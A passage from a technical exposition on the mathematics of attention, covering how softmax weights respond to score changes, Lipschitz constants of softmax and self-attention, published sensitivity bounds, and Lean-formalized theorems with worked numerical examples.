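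The variance is zero only when all the coordinates of w are equal. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) states both this fact and the shift invariance that explains it. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, gives a stronger inequality: the dot product is at least twice the squared length of the change in the weights. In the example, that lower bound is 0.037.

If only one score rises, the dot product reduces to that rise times the change in that key's weight. The monotone-operator property therefore implies that this weight does not fall, but it implies nothing about the other keys' weights. The identity map, for example, is a monotone operator, and raising one of its inputs leaves every other output unchanged.

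Log-sum-exp also increases with each score, as eCampusOntario's *Log-Sum-Exp (LSE) Function and Properties* notes, but this property concerns the denominator, not the weights. Convexity has uses beyond this inequality, including in Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), which studies small transformers that find the largest of K numbers.

### The output moves toward a value, not upward

The attention output is o = p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ. Raising sᵢ changes the weights by column i of the Jacobian, so

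∂o/∂sᵢ = pᵢvᵢ − pᵢ(p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ) = pᵢ(vᵢ − o)

As key i's score increases, the output moves toward value i at a rate equal to the key's weight times the remaining distance. A coordinate of the output rises only if value i is higher there.

In the running example, the third value, (2, −1), is lower than the output, (2.057, 1.353), in both coordinates, so both output coordinates should fall when the third score rises. The formula gives a rate of 0.426 × (−0.057, −2.353), or about (−0.024, −1.002) per unit of score. Raising the score from 0.5 to 1.0 makes the exponentials 1, 1.221 and 2.718, with a total of 4.940. The weights become 0.202, 0.247 and 0.550, and the output becomes (2.045, 0.844). The third key's weight rises by 0.124, and the output coordinates fall by 0.012 and 0.510. Applying the initial rate to the score increase of 0.5 would predict falls of 0.012 and 0.501.

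The path is exactly straight because the first two weights keep their ratio, so the output is always a mixture of the third value and one fixed average of the other two, (2.100, 3.100). As the third score rises, the output moves from that average toward (2, −1). Each coordinate moves in only one direction, but that direction depends on the other scores. If the first score were 1 instead of 0, the average of the first two values would have a first coordinate of 1.620, and raising the third score would raise the output's first coordinate toward 2 instead of lowering it.

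The attention output cannot be nondecreasing in every score unless all the value vectors are equal. The derivative of the output o with respect to score i is pᵢ(vᵢ − o), and these derivatives sum to o − o = 0 over all the keys. So if raising one score raises some output coordinate, raising another score must lower that coordinate.

### From scores to tokens, and through later layers

A user changes tokens, not scores, and a token supplies both a key and a value. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) analyses a smoothed maximum that is equivalent to attention with a fixed query and one-dimensional tokens. Each number uᵢ is its own value, and its score is β·uᵢ. The derivative of the weighted average o with respect to uᵢ is

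wᵢ(1 + β(uᵢ − o))

where wᵢ is the attention weight. The 1 is the effect of the larger value, and β(uᵢ − o) is the effect of the higher score. The total is negative whenever uᵢ is more than 1/β below the average. With β = 1 and tokens 0 and 3, the average is 2.858. Raising the first token from 0 to 1 lowers it to 2.762, because the token takes weight away from the 3 faster than its own increase makes up for.

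In self-attention the token is also a query. Suppose the tokens are single numbers and Wq, Wk and Wv all equal 1, so that sᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ. With tokens 3 and 4.5, the output at the first position is 4.484. Its derivative with respect to the first token has three parts:

- +0.0110 through the value, which is the token's attention weight.
- −0.0489 through the key, since more weight goes to the smaller token.
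- +0.0244 through the query, since a larger query stretches the gap between the two scores in favour of the larger token.

The sum is −0.0135, and raising the token from 3 to 3.3 lowers the output to 4.478. Every trained weight in this example is positive, so monotonicity can fail without negative matrix entries.

Monotonicity can fail in more ways once later layers are included. Negative entries in the output matrix or the feed-forward network turn increases into decreases, and layer normalization subtracts a mean, so raising one coordinate lowers the others. A change in an early layer also alters queries and keys in the layers above it. The response claim still holds in every row of every layer, but its premise that only one score changes is no longer met.

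A larger weight need not mean a larger influence. *Sightline* proves in Lean that, for every attention pattern, there are heads where a small change at a given position has no first-order effect on the output, even if that position receives almost all the weight. Heads can also cancel each other. In one construction, the first head gives weight 0.6 to passage A and 0.4 to passage B. A second head attends to A and writes −0.6 times what the first head would write if it gave A all its weight. The contributions of A cancel, so only B affects the result. But every head gives A at least as much weight as B, so any measure of influence that only increases with the attention weights must rank A at least as high as B.

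### What Lean has checked

The order and response claims are elementary, but the published lists of softmax theorems leave them out. All three theorems in TorchLean's softmax file are about sums equal to one. *Power law graph attention* (2026) lists theorems on positivity, the row sum, shift invariance and the convex-hull bound, with matching results for masked weights. In *A Quantum Roadmap for Softmax Attention*, Reinhardt and Hauser (2026) use Lean to prove that softmax weights are positive and that a formula from quantum measurement reproduces them. LeanCert, a Lean library, defines softmax by the formula 1/(1 + Σ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)), which nearly shows how a key's weight responds to its own score, but the library's soundness proofs are about intervals that must contain the result.

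Lean has checked the formula for the Jacobian. LeanDojo's *NN.Proofs.Autograd.FDeriv.Softmax*, another TorchLean file, proves that softmax is differentiable everywhere and that a small change dx in the scores changes weight i by pᵢ(dxᵢ − p · dx), which is row i of J applied to dx. The file also proves that J is symmetric, but it lists no theorem about the signs of the entries or about wᵀJw, so the response claim and the monotone-operator inequality each still need one more step. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a project with proofs of gradient rules up to the body of a vision transformer. Those proofs assume 30 axioms, and their conclusions are guaranteed only if the axioms are true.

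*Sightline* contains a machine-checked counterpart to the formula for the output's movement, a lemma that gives the derivative of a head's output at position t with respect to the normalized vector at an earlier position s. Before the output matrix is applied, the derivative has two terms. One comes from the value at s, and the other comes from the key and contains aₜₛ(vₛ − o), the expression derived above.

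With the definition of softmax given earlier, the missing theorems can take this form:

```lean
theorem softmax_lt_iff {ι : Type} [Fintype ι] (s : ι → ℝ) (i j : ι) :
    softmax s i < softmax s j ↔ s i < s j := by
  sorry

theorem softmax_own {ι : Type} [Fintype ι] [DecidableEq ι] [Nontrivial ι]
    (s : ι → ℝ) (i : ι) :
    StrictMono (fun t : ℝ => softmax (Function.update s i t) i) := by
  sorry

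theorem softmax_other {ι : Type} [Fintype ι] [DecidableEq ι]
    (s : ι → ℝ) (i j : ι) (h : j ≠ i) :
    StrictAnti (fun t : ℝ => softmax (Function.update s i t) j) := by
  sorry
```

`Function.update s i t` is the score vector s with its i-th entry replaced by t. `StrictMono` and `StrictAnti` mean strictly increasing and strictly decreasing.

The order theorem needs a positive denominator and the fact that the exponential preserves strict inequalities, which Mathlib has as `Real.exp_lt_exp`. It does not need an assumption that keys exist, because i is already a key.

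The other two follow from writing the denominator as exp(t) + R, where R is the sum over the remaining keys. `Nontrivial` guarantees a second key, so R is positive. If t < t′, then exp(t)·R < exp(t′)·R. Adding exp(t)·exp(t′) to both sides and dividing by the two denominators gives the inequality for the key's own weight. Every other weight decreases because its numerator stays the same while its denominator grows. A version for TorchLean's softmax needs one more step, because raising a score can change the maximum that the code subtracts. The equivalence theorem in the library's documentation, LeanDojo's *TorchLean API*, supplies that step.

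Whether Mathlib already contains the convexity of log-sum-exp is harder to settle. A query for its convexity predicate, `ConvexOn`, on the search engine Loogle finds 229 declarations and displays only the first 200. A Lean proof of the monotone-operator inequality could avoid convexity altogether. Let p and q be the weights for scores s and t. Then sᵢ − tᵢ equals log pᵢ − log qᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every key. The constant drops out of the dot product because p and q both sum to one, which leaves

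(p − q) · (s − t) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(log pᵢ − log qᵢ)

The logarithm is increasing, so the two factors in each term never have opposite signs, and no term is negative.

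## Is attention Lipschitz continuous, and with what constant?

Softmax is Lipschitz continuous with constant 1/2, but dot-product self-attention has no finite constant, because its output can change arbitrarily fast when the token vectors are large enough. If the length of the token vectors is bounded, the constant is finite, but it can be large and depends on the choice of norm.

### Softmax alone

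In row i of the softmax Jacobian J, the diagonal entry is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the negative entries add up to the same amount in absolute value. Therefore

|Jᵢ₁| + … + |Jᵢₙ| = 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ 1/2

with equality when pᵢ = 1/2. This sum is the fastest rate at which weight i can change when every score moves by at most one unit. Adding up the changes along the straight line between two score vectors gives a bound for any pair: if no score differs by more than δ, no attention weight differs by more than δ/2.

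Nair extends the constant to every r-norm, ‖x‖ᵣ = (|x₁|ʳ + … + |xₙ|ʳ)^(1/r) with r ≥ 1. The case r = 2 is Euclidean length, and r = ∞ means the largest absolute coordinate. The norm ‖J‖ᵣ of a matrix J is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector, measured in the r-norm.

1. For r = ∞, the matrix norm is the largest absolute row sum, so ‖J‖∞ ≤ 1/2.
2. For r = 1, it is the largest absolute column sum. J is symmetric, so ‖J‖₁ ≤ 1/2 as well.
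3. For any r in between, an interpolation inequality gives ‖J‖ᵣ ≤ ‖J‖₁^(1/r) · ‖J‖∞^(1 − 1/r). The two exponents add up to one, so the right-hand side is at most 1/2.

There is also a shorter proof for Euclidean length. The quantity wᵀJw is a variance of the coordinates of w. If a and b are the smallest and largest coordinates, this variance is at most (a − b)²/4. Since (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), the variance is at most half the squared length of w.

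The constant can't be smaller than 1/2, as the case of two equal scores shows. Both weights are then 1/2, every entry of the Jacobian J is 1/4 or −1/4, and J maps (1, −1) to (1/2, −1/2), which is half as long. For example, moving the scores from (0, 0) to (0.1, −0.1) moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.5498, 0.4502), so the weights change by about 0.498 times as much as the scores.

With more than two keys, whether any scores give a rate of exactly 1/2 depends on the norm. For r = 1 and r = ∞, the scores ln(n − 1), 0, …, 0 do so for every n ≥ 2, because they give the first key a weight of exactly 1/2. For 1 < r < ∞, the rate reaches 1/2 only when n = 2. With three or more keys, the weights would have to be 1/2, 1/2 and zeros, and softmax never produces a zero. Keeping two scores equal and lowering the others brings the rate arbitrarily close to 1/2, so the Lipschitz constant is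 still 1/2. With a single key, the constant is 0.

Many earlier papers used the constant 1, which is valid but twice as large as necessary. The value 1/4, which Nair attributes to a 2022 paper by Xu and colleagues on certifiably robust transformers, is too small. In the example above, it would limit the change in each weight to 0.025. However, 1/4 does bound how fast a weight changes when only its own score changes, because that rate is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/4.

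Some arguments would still hold despite the mistake. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a transformer's output is Lipschitz in its trained weights if layer normalization adds a positive constant to the variance. The lemma establishes only that some finite constant exists, so replacing 1/4 with 1/2 in such an argument changes the constant but not the conclusion. A robustness certificate, however, depends on the constant's value. If that value is half the true one, the certificate can classify as safe a neighbourhood twice as wide as the proof supports.

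Trained models also come close to the worst case. Nair randomly perturbed attention scores from GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B and found ratios of up to 0.4999 and 0.4995.

### Why self-attention has no global constant

In self-attention, the scores are products of tokens, so doubling every token quadruples every score. The softmax bound limits how much the attention weights change when the scores change, but nothing limits how fast the scores change with the tokens, or how far apart the values are.

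Take three one-dimensional tokens, 0, R and −R, and let Wq, Wk and Wv all equal 1. The first token's query is 0, so its three scores are 0, its weights are 1/3 each, and its output is 0. The derivative of that output with respect to the first token has three parts:

- 1/3 through the value, which is the token's attention weight.
- 0 through the key, because the query multiplies this effect and the query is 0.
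- 2R²/3 through the query. Raising the first token raises score j at the rate xⱼ, so the output changes at the rate Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − o)xⱼ = (R² + R²)/3.

The total is 2R²/3 + 1/3, which is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. For any constant L, the total exceeds L when R is large enough. The effect also occurs for finite changes. With R = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 57.5.

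Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved the general result, and the example is a special case of their argument. They observed that the query's contribution is proportional to the variance of the tokens under the attention weights. If token i is zero, its attention weights are uniform wherever the other tokens lie, so moving those tokens apart increases the variance without limit. The proof covers every r-norm, tokens of any dimension and any number of heads, as long as the weight matrices are not zero. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't make attention Lipschitz.

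Lipschitz continuity fails because token size is unbounded. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a survey, attributes the failure to unbounded sequence length, but the example has only three tokens, so length cannot be the cause.

The steep region can be very small. With R = 10, the derivative is 67 when the first token is 0 but only about 0.009 when it is 1, because the token at 10 then receives almost all the weight. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) prove more generally in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that if a fixed sequence of n tokens is scaled up, the local Lipschitz constant eventually stays below a bound close to ‖Wv‖√n, except for a set of sequences with zero volume. That set includes the sequences that contain a zero token. A random search for steep inputs could therefore miss them, although the Lipschitz constant must hold for them too.

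### Bounds for tokens of limited length

Real transformers normalize tokens before they reach attention. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) shows that if layer normalization has scale γ and shift β, the root-mean-square size of its output is at most max|γ| + max|β|. Every token that enters attention therefore has length at most some R, so attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on these inputs. However, the Lipschitz constant of normalization itself can be as large as max|γ|/√ε, where ε is the small constant added to the variance. For γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, this is about 316.

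Castin and colleagues bound one attention head for n tokens of length at most R. Write A for WqᵀWk/√d, so that the score is sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀAxⱼ, and ‖A‖ for the most A can stretch a vector in Euclidean length. With changes measured by the combined Euclidean length over all tokens, the Lipschitz constant is at most

√3 · ‖Wv‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

For causal attention, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1. Both versions grow like the square root of the sequence length. A factor of √n can arise when every position gives nearly all its weight to one token. Moving that token by δ then moves all n outputs by about δ, for a combined change of length about √n · δ.

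The √n growth rate cannot be improved for realistic sequence lengths. Castin and colleagues also prove that, for Wv equal to the identity, the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 as long as n ≤ 1 + exp(2R²γ), where γ now denotes a number computed from the eigenvalues of A. In pretrained BERT and GPT-2, R²γ is between about 100 and 1,000, so the condition allows more than 10⁸⁶ tokens. Both bounds grow as √n, but they differ by a factor of about 7‖A‖R², which is at least several hundred in these models.

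Another bound, ‖Wv‖(1 + 3‖A‖R²)exp(2‖A‖R²), is meant for very long sequences and does not depend on the sequence length n. When ‖A‖R² = 100, the exponential alone is about 10⁸⁷, so this bound is too large to be useful in practice.

They measured the local Lipschitz constant of individual attention layers on extracts from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, each 2 to 100 tokens long. The constant grew roughly like n^(1/4) in BERT, with and without a causal mask, and in an untrained GPT-2. They then constructed inputs on which it grew at close to √n. In these inputs, one token had norm R along an eigenvector of A. Depending on A's eigenvalues, the others were all either at half that norm in the same direction or at the opposite point. For BERT, the constructed tokens had about the same norm as tokens from real text, though real text may never produce these inputs.

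In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the local constant sometimes grew faster than √n. Castin and colleagues suggest that the length of the token vectors changes with sequence length in this model, which would be consistent with the theorem because the theorem holds R fixed. From 100 to 10,000 tokens, growth like n^(1/4) multiplies the constant by about 3.2 and growth like √n by 10. The measurements stop at 100 tokens, so they don't show which rate applies at the lengths current language models handle.

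### Bounds that use the attention pattern

The bounds so far depend only on the weight matrices, the number of tokens and their size. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, also use the attention weights at a given input. Let P be the matrix of attention weights, X the matrix of tokens, and Jᵢ the softmax Jacobian for row i of P. In Euclidean length, the Jacobian of a head has norm at most

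‖Wv‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖Jᵢ‖)

The first term is the effect of changing the values with the attention weights fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the weights. The second term is zero if each query's weight is all on one key, because the derivative of softmax is zero there.

The norm ‖Jᵢ‖ has a simple and accurate bound. If p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the largest and second-largest weights in row i, then ‖Jᵢ‖ ≤ p₍₁₎(1 − p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎). In the running example, with weights 0.258, 0.316 and 0.426, the true norm is 0.372, this bound is 0.379 and the row-sum bound is 0.489. Across the heads and layers of ViT-L, a large image transformer, the average relative error was 3.5% for this bound and 85% for the row-sum bound.

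Yudin and colleagues compared bounds for whole attention heads on 5,000 ImageNet images, each split into 196 tokens. Their own bound was the tightest for every head and layer. In the worst case it grows linearly in n rather than as √n, so its advantage comes from the attention patterns that occur in practice. They also improved the bound of Castin and colleagues to ‖Wv‖√n(1 + 2R²‖A‖).

A bound that depends on the attention pattern applies at one input. The pattern changes with the input, and continuity guarantees only that a similar bound holds on some neighbourhood of unspecified size. Certifying a given neighbourhood requires bounding the formula over all of it.

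Yudin and colleagues also used the formula to try to make models less sensitive. They added a penalty on the logarithm of p₍₁₎(1 − p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎) to the training objective, which pushes attention toward either very even or very concentrated patterns. Under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 4/255, the penalty raised an image classifier's accuracy on the CIFAR-100 dataset from 13.1% to only 18.9%. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.1% to 88.8%.

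### Emadi's exact sensitivity factor

Emadi instead measures a change in the input by the largest change in any score, and a change in the output by the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. That sum is twice the total variation distance, which is the amount of attention that moves from some keys to others. The sensitivity of softmax has an exact formula in these norms.

Let x be a direction in which the scores move, with every coordinate between −1 and 1. The task is to maximize ‖Jx‖₁.

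1. Row i of J applied to x gives (Jx)ᵢ = pᵢ(xᵢ − p · x).
2. The function ‖Jx‖₁ is convex, so its maximum over the cube of allowed directions occurs at a corner, where every xᵢ is +1 or −1.
3. Let S be the set of keys with xᵢ = +1, and p(S) their total weight. Then p · x = p(S) − (1 − p(S)) = 2p(S) − 1.
4. For a key in S, (Jx)ᵢ = 2pᵢ(1 − p(S)). For any other key, (Jx)ᵢ = −2pᵢp(S).
5. The absolute values over S add up to 2p(S)(1 − p(S)). The other keys have total weight 1 − p(S), so theirs add up to the same amount.

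The sum is 4p(S)(1 − p(S)), and each corner corresponds to one set S. The sensitivity is therefore

θ(p) = max over S of 4p(S)(1 − p(S))

Since θ(p) is never more than 1, adding up the changes along the line between two score vectors shows that the total absolute change in the attention weights is at most the largest change in any score. The constant is 1 rather than 1/2 only because the norms are different. If the scores are first divided by a temperature τ, the sensitivity is θ(p)/τ.

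In the running example, the third key alone is the subset with weight closest to one half, so θ = 4 × 0.426 × 0.574 = 0.978. Raising the third score by 0.1 and lowering the other two by 0.1 should change the weights by about 0.0978 in total. The actual change is 0.0989, which is within the global limit of 0.1.

The factor θ depends on how evenly the weights can be split into two groups. The unequal weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 can be split into two groups that each sum to one half, so θ = 1. If one key has weight p_max of at least one half, the best split separates it from all the others, and θ = 4p_max(1 − p_max). For p_max = 0.9 this is 0.36. The bound θ ≥ 1 − p_max² always holds. If the weights are added one at a time until the total passes one half, the total just before or just after the last addition is within p_max/2 of one half. Taking the keys in that total as S gives the inequality.

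When attention is uniform, how sensitive softmax appears depends heavily on the choice of norm. With 1,000 equal weights, the Euclidean norm of J is only 1/1000, but θ is 1, its largest possible value. Raising half the scores by a small δ and lowering the rest by δ changes each weight by only δ/1000, but the absolute values of those changes add up to δ.

Emadi trained three GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters for 2,000 updates and tracked θ. Computing θ exactly requires finding the subset S whose weight is closest to one half, which is hard for long rows, so Emadi chose S greedily. Any choice of S gives a lower bound on θ. The average largest weight in a row rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but the median lower bound stayed at or above 0.995 in every sampled layer. A minority of rows became much less sensitive, with largest weights near 0.9. These results come from early training, so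 they don't establish how finished models behave.

The factor leads to a bound for a whole head if we measure changes by the token that moves furthest. Suppose every token has length at most B and none moves by more than δ.

- With the attention weights fixed, the output is an average of values that each move by at most ‖Wv‖δ, so it moves by at most that much.
- To first order, each score changes by at most 2B‖Wq‖‖Wk‖δ/√d, because both the query and the key move.
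- The weights in a row then change by at most θ times that amount in total, and no value is longer than B‖Wv‖.

The local constant is therefore at most

‖Wv‖ · (1 + θ · 2B²‖Wq‖‖Wk‖/√d)

where θ is the largest factor in any row. Replacing θ with 1 gives a Lipschitz constant for all inputs with tokens of length at most B. Neither bound contains the sequence length, because an average never moves further than the value that moves furthest. Returning to the combined length over all tokens can cost a factor of √n.

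For the tokens 0, 10 and −10 from the earlier example, the true rate of change is 67.0 measured in combined length and 67.7 measured by the token that moves furthest.

| Bound | Where it holds | Measure of change | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudin and colleagues | at this input | combined length | 134 |
| Yudin and colleagues, improved √n bound | all tokens up to length 10 | combined length | 348 |
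| Castin and colleagues | all tokens up to length 10 | combined length | 625 |
| Emadi | at this input | furthest-moving token | 179 |
| Emadi | all tokens up to length 10 | furthest-moving token | 201 |

The constants are larger for a layer of BERT's shape, with 768-dimensional tokens and 12 heads. If the entries of each token have a root mean square of 1, then B² = 768, and the attention-weight term is 2 × 768/8 = 192 per head, even if every weight matrix has norm 1. Emadi's multi-head bound adds the bounds for each head, which gives 12 × (192 + 1) = 2,316.

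An earlier version of Emadi's paper missed the case of an odd number of equal weights, where θ is 1 − 1/n² instead of 1. Lean would not have accepted a proof that missed this case. The earlier version also contained claims about depth, which Emadi removed after a reader found a counterexample to one theorem and reviewers found an error in the derivation.

### Attention designed to have a global bound

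Some applications need a Lipschitz constant that holds for every input. For example, a residual block x + f(x) is guaranteed to be invertible if f has a constant below 1. Several designs provide such a constant by changing how attention computes its scores.

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a squared distance:

sᵢⱼ = −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖²/√d

This is called L2 attention. Expanding the square gives 2qᵢ · kⱼ − ‖qᵢ‖² − ‖kⱼ‖². The term ‖qᵢ‖² is the same for every key, so softmax ignores it. L2 attention is therefore dot-product attention, with the dot product doubled, plus a penalty on long keys. The penalty removes the problem in the earlier example, because distant tokens no longer receive a third of the weight each:

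| R | Derivative with dot products | Derivative with L2 attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.00 |

The general bound requires Wq = Wk in each head, and Kim and colleagues prove that L2 attention is not Lipschitz for arbitrary, separate matrices. They also multiply each head's output by a matrix built from Wq. The resulting constant depends on the trained weights and grows like log n for the largest change in any coordinate, and like √n · log n for combined Euclidean length.

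Using the same matrix for queries and keys restricts how a head can distribute its attention. The score of token i for token j equals the score of j for i, and a token's score for itself is 0, the highest possible value. No other token can therefore receive more weight than the token itself, so none can receive more than half of the total. Such a head cannot attend almost entirely to the previous token, as a head with ordinary dot-product attention can.

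Another approach divides queries and keys by their lengths, so the score becomes τ times the cosine of the angle between them. LipsFormer, a 2023 design by Qi and colleagues, uses this scaled cosine attention. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, it also replaces layer normalization with a version called CenterNorm and puts weights on the residual connections. When a vector x is near zero, a tiny change can reverse its direction, so a practical normalization divides by √(‖x‖² + ε) instead of ‖x‖.

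Normalizing queries and keys gives a global Lipschitz bound only if the values are bounded too. With only queries and keys normalized, the tokens 0, R and −R give a derivative of about 2τR/(3√ε), which grows without limit because the values do. Nair gives a Lipschitz bound for scaled cosine attention that contains n²ντ‖Wk‖/√ε, where ν scales the output. With 1,000 tokens and ε = 10⁻⁶, this expression is a billion times ντ‖Wk‖.

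The n² comes from the method of proof. Suppose the values are normalized in the same way as the queries and keys, and no token moves by more than δ. Each normalized query then moves by at most ‖Wq‖δ/√ε, and the same holds for keys and values with their own matrices. All these vectors have length at most 1, so no score changes by more than τ(‖Wq‖ + ‖Wk‖)δ/√ε. By the inequality that follows from θ ≤ 1, the weights in a row change by at most that much in total. The output therefore moves by at most

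ν(‖Wv‖ + τ‖Wq‖ + τ‖Wk‖)δ/√ε

This bound has no factor of n, and it grows by at most a factor of √n when measured in combined length. It still has a factor of 1/√ε, which is 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶.

Cosine scores also limit how sharply a head can focus, because they lie between −τ and τ. For one key among 1,000 to receive half the weight, τ must be at least about 3.5, and a larger τ raises the Lipschitz bound.

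*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) treats each attention layer as a step of gradient descent. The layer is 1-Lipschitz if the step is small enough, but how small depends on the set of possible inputs, so the guarantee is for a bounded region. The constant 1 also applies only when one token changes and the context it attends to stays fixed. A separate constant, which may be larger than 1, covers changes in the context.

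The simplest option is to keep attention unchanged and divide its output by a known bound on its Lipschitz constant. This works for inputs of limited size, but a loose bound makes the layer almost useless. Castin and colleagues warn that dividing by their length-independent bound would dramatically reduce expressive power on short sequences. Even dividing by 2,316, the bound for a layer of BERT's shape, would make the attention output tiny compared with the input, which the residual connection would pass through at full size.

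## Which sensitivity bounds has Lean checked, and do they survive many layers?

Lean has checked bounds on how much a small change at one position can affect another through attention, and on how far attention weights can move when scores change. It has also checked the rules for combining such bounds across layers. The combined bounds are true but usually too large to be informative, because the constants multiply and a large model has dozens of layers.

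### One head and one earlier position

*Sightline* asks which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output. In a causal transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so the analysis starts with a single head. Suppose the normalized vector at an earlier position s changes slightly. The query at position t does not depend on s, so the change can reach the head's output o at t in only two ways:

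- Through the value. The value at s enters the average with weight aₜₛ, which contributes aₜₛWv to the derivative.
- Through the key. A change in the key changes the score at the rate qₜᵀWk/√d, and raising that score moves the average toward vₛ at the rate aₜₛ(vₛ − o). The contribution is aₜₛ(vₛ − o)qₜᵀWk/√d.

Adding the two and multiplying by the output matrix Wo gives the full derivative. Its norm is at most

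aₜₛ · ‖Wo‖ · (‖Wv‖ + ‖vₛ − o‖ · ‖qₜ‖ · ‖Wk‖/√d)

Both contributions contain the attention weight aₜₛ. If the rest of the expression is moderate in size, a head that barely attends to a position passes on almost none of a small change there.

In the running example, the weights are 0.258, 0.316 and 0.426. If every matrix has norm 1 and ‖qₜ‖/√d is also 1, the bounds for the three positions are 0.578, 1.204 and 1.429. The second position has three quarters of the third's weight, but its bound is only 16% lower because its value is further from the output.

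### Stacks of causal layers

In a deep model, a change can also travel through intermediate positions. *Sightline* follows it with one number Bₜ per position. Before the first layer, Bₜ is 1 for positions in the part of the prompt that changes and 0 for all others. Each layer then replaces Bₜ with

Λₜ · Bₜ + ρₜ · Σ aₜᵢ · cₜᵢ · Bᵢ

where the sum runs over all heads and all earlier positions i. Here Λₜ limits how strongly the layer's output at t depends on its own input at t, and ρₜ limits the effect of the steps after attention. The constant cₜᵢ is the one-head bound without its attention weight, multiplied by the norm of layer normalization's derivative at i.

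The theorem is that, after any number of layers, the derivative of the vector at position t with respect to the changed embeddings has norm at most Bₜ. The proof is by induction. The chain rule splits the derivative into one part for each position i ≤ t, and the one-head bound applies to every part with i < t.

If no chain of attention leads from the changed part to t, then Bₜ is 0 and so is the derivative. Softmax gives every allowed key a positive weight, so in exact arithmetic only a mask can cause this. Some models have layers in which each position attends only to itself and a fixed number of positions just before it. If that number is three, two such layers carry information at most six positions forward, so the derivative at t with respect to any position more than six before t is exactly zero.

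The Lean code has 12 modules and covers all 13 results in the paper. The stack theorem assumes that layers are differentiable along the forward pass and that only attention passes information between positions. The code proves the second assumption from the definition of a causal pre-norm layer, so only differentiability remains an assumption. Smooth activation functions are differentiable everywhere, but ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not differentiable at zero.

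### Why a faint reading doesn't rule out influence

The stack theorem concerns derivatives at one recorded input. *Sightline* contains a Lean proof that a small derivative there does not mean a larger change would have a small effect.

In the construction, a head attends to two positions. One holds a number u and has score βu, and the other always has score 0. Their values favour different output words. With β = 20 and u = −1, the first position's attention weight is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, so any bound proportional to that weight is tiny. But changing u to 1 raises the weight to almost 1 and changes the output word.

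The weight a changes with u at the rate βa(1 − a), which is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ at u = −1 and 5 at u = 0. A Lipschitz constant for the whole range from −1 to 1 must therefore be at least 5, which the derivative at the recorded input does not show.

Other common measures of influence fail in similar ways. The gradient of an output word's log-probability contains a factor that shrinks to zero as the word's probability approaches 1, even if the prompt text being tested is the reason the model chose that word. Another test removes a passage and checks whether the output changes, but it fails if the prompt contains a second copy of the passage.

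Real prompts were less extreme. *Sightline* examined 11,746 cases in which part of a prompt influenced the output of the language model Qwen3-8B, and in every case at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads gave that part a weight of 0.01 or more. The tool therefore uses attention weights as evidence, learns from labelled examples which of them matter, and sets its threshold statistically. With a target of missing 1% of true influences, it missed about 1% and correctly discarded 43.9% to 65.6% of the parts that had no influence, depending on the model. The guarantee on the miss rate is an average over new cases that resemble the calibration data, so it cannot certify any single case.

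### How far attention weights move when scores move

A text generator can save memory by storing its cached keys and values with fewer bits. This is called quantization, and it introduces small errors into the scores. In *WitCert*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) bound the resulting change in attention while the model runs. They measure this change by total variation, the amount of attention that moves from some keys to others. If the total variation is D and the values are exact, the output moves by at most 2D times the length of the longest value vector.

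Let p be the exact attention weights and p̃ the weights computed from the compressed keys. Suppose the error εₜ in the score of key t has absolute value at most cₜ, and let A be the average of exp(cₜ) under the weights p̃. The theorem bounds the total variation between p and p̃ by (A² − 1)/2.

1. Undoing the errors gives pₜ/p̃ₜ = exp(−εₜ)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(−εₜ) under p̃.
2. Z is at most A. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is also at least 1/A.
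3. The ratio pₜ/p̃ₜ therefore lies between 1/(A·exp(cₜ)) and A·exp(cₜ), so it differs from 1 by at most A·exp(cₜ) − 1.
4. Total variation is half the average of |pₜ/p̃ₜ − 1| under p̃, which is at most (A·A − 1)/2.

If every error is at most ε, then A is at most e^ε and the bound becomes (e^(2ε) − 1)/2. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory*, use this version and print its Lean statement. With `sorry` in place of the published proof, it can take this form:

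```lean
theorem softmax_tv_bridge {ι : Type} [Fintype ι] [Nonempty ι]
    (s s' : ι → ℝ) (ε : ℝ) (hε : 0 ≤ ε)
    (h : ∀ t, |s t - s' t| ≤ ε) :
    TV (softmax s') (softmax s) ≤ 1 / 2 * (Real.exp ε ^ 2 - 1) := by
  sorry
```

The published proof depends only on the three standard axioms. A script extracts the printed statements and axiom lists directly from Lean, which prevents copying errors.

The theorem is correct but far from the best possible. Emadi's factor θ is at most 1, so the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most ε. Total variation is half that sum, so it is at most ε/2. The sharpest bound in terms of ε is tanh(ε/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent:

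- For any set S of keys, the odds p(S)/(1 − p(S)) equal the sum of the exponentials over S divided by the sum over the other keys.
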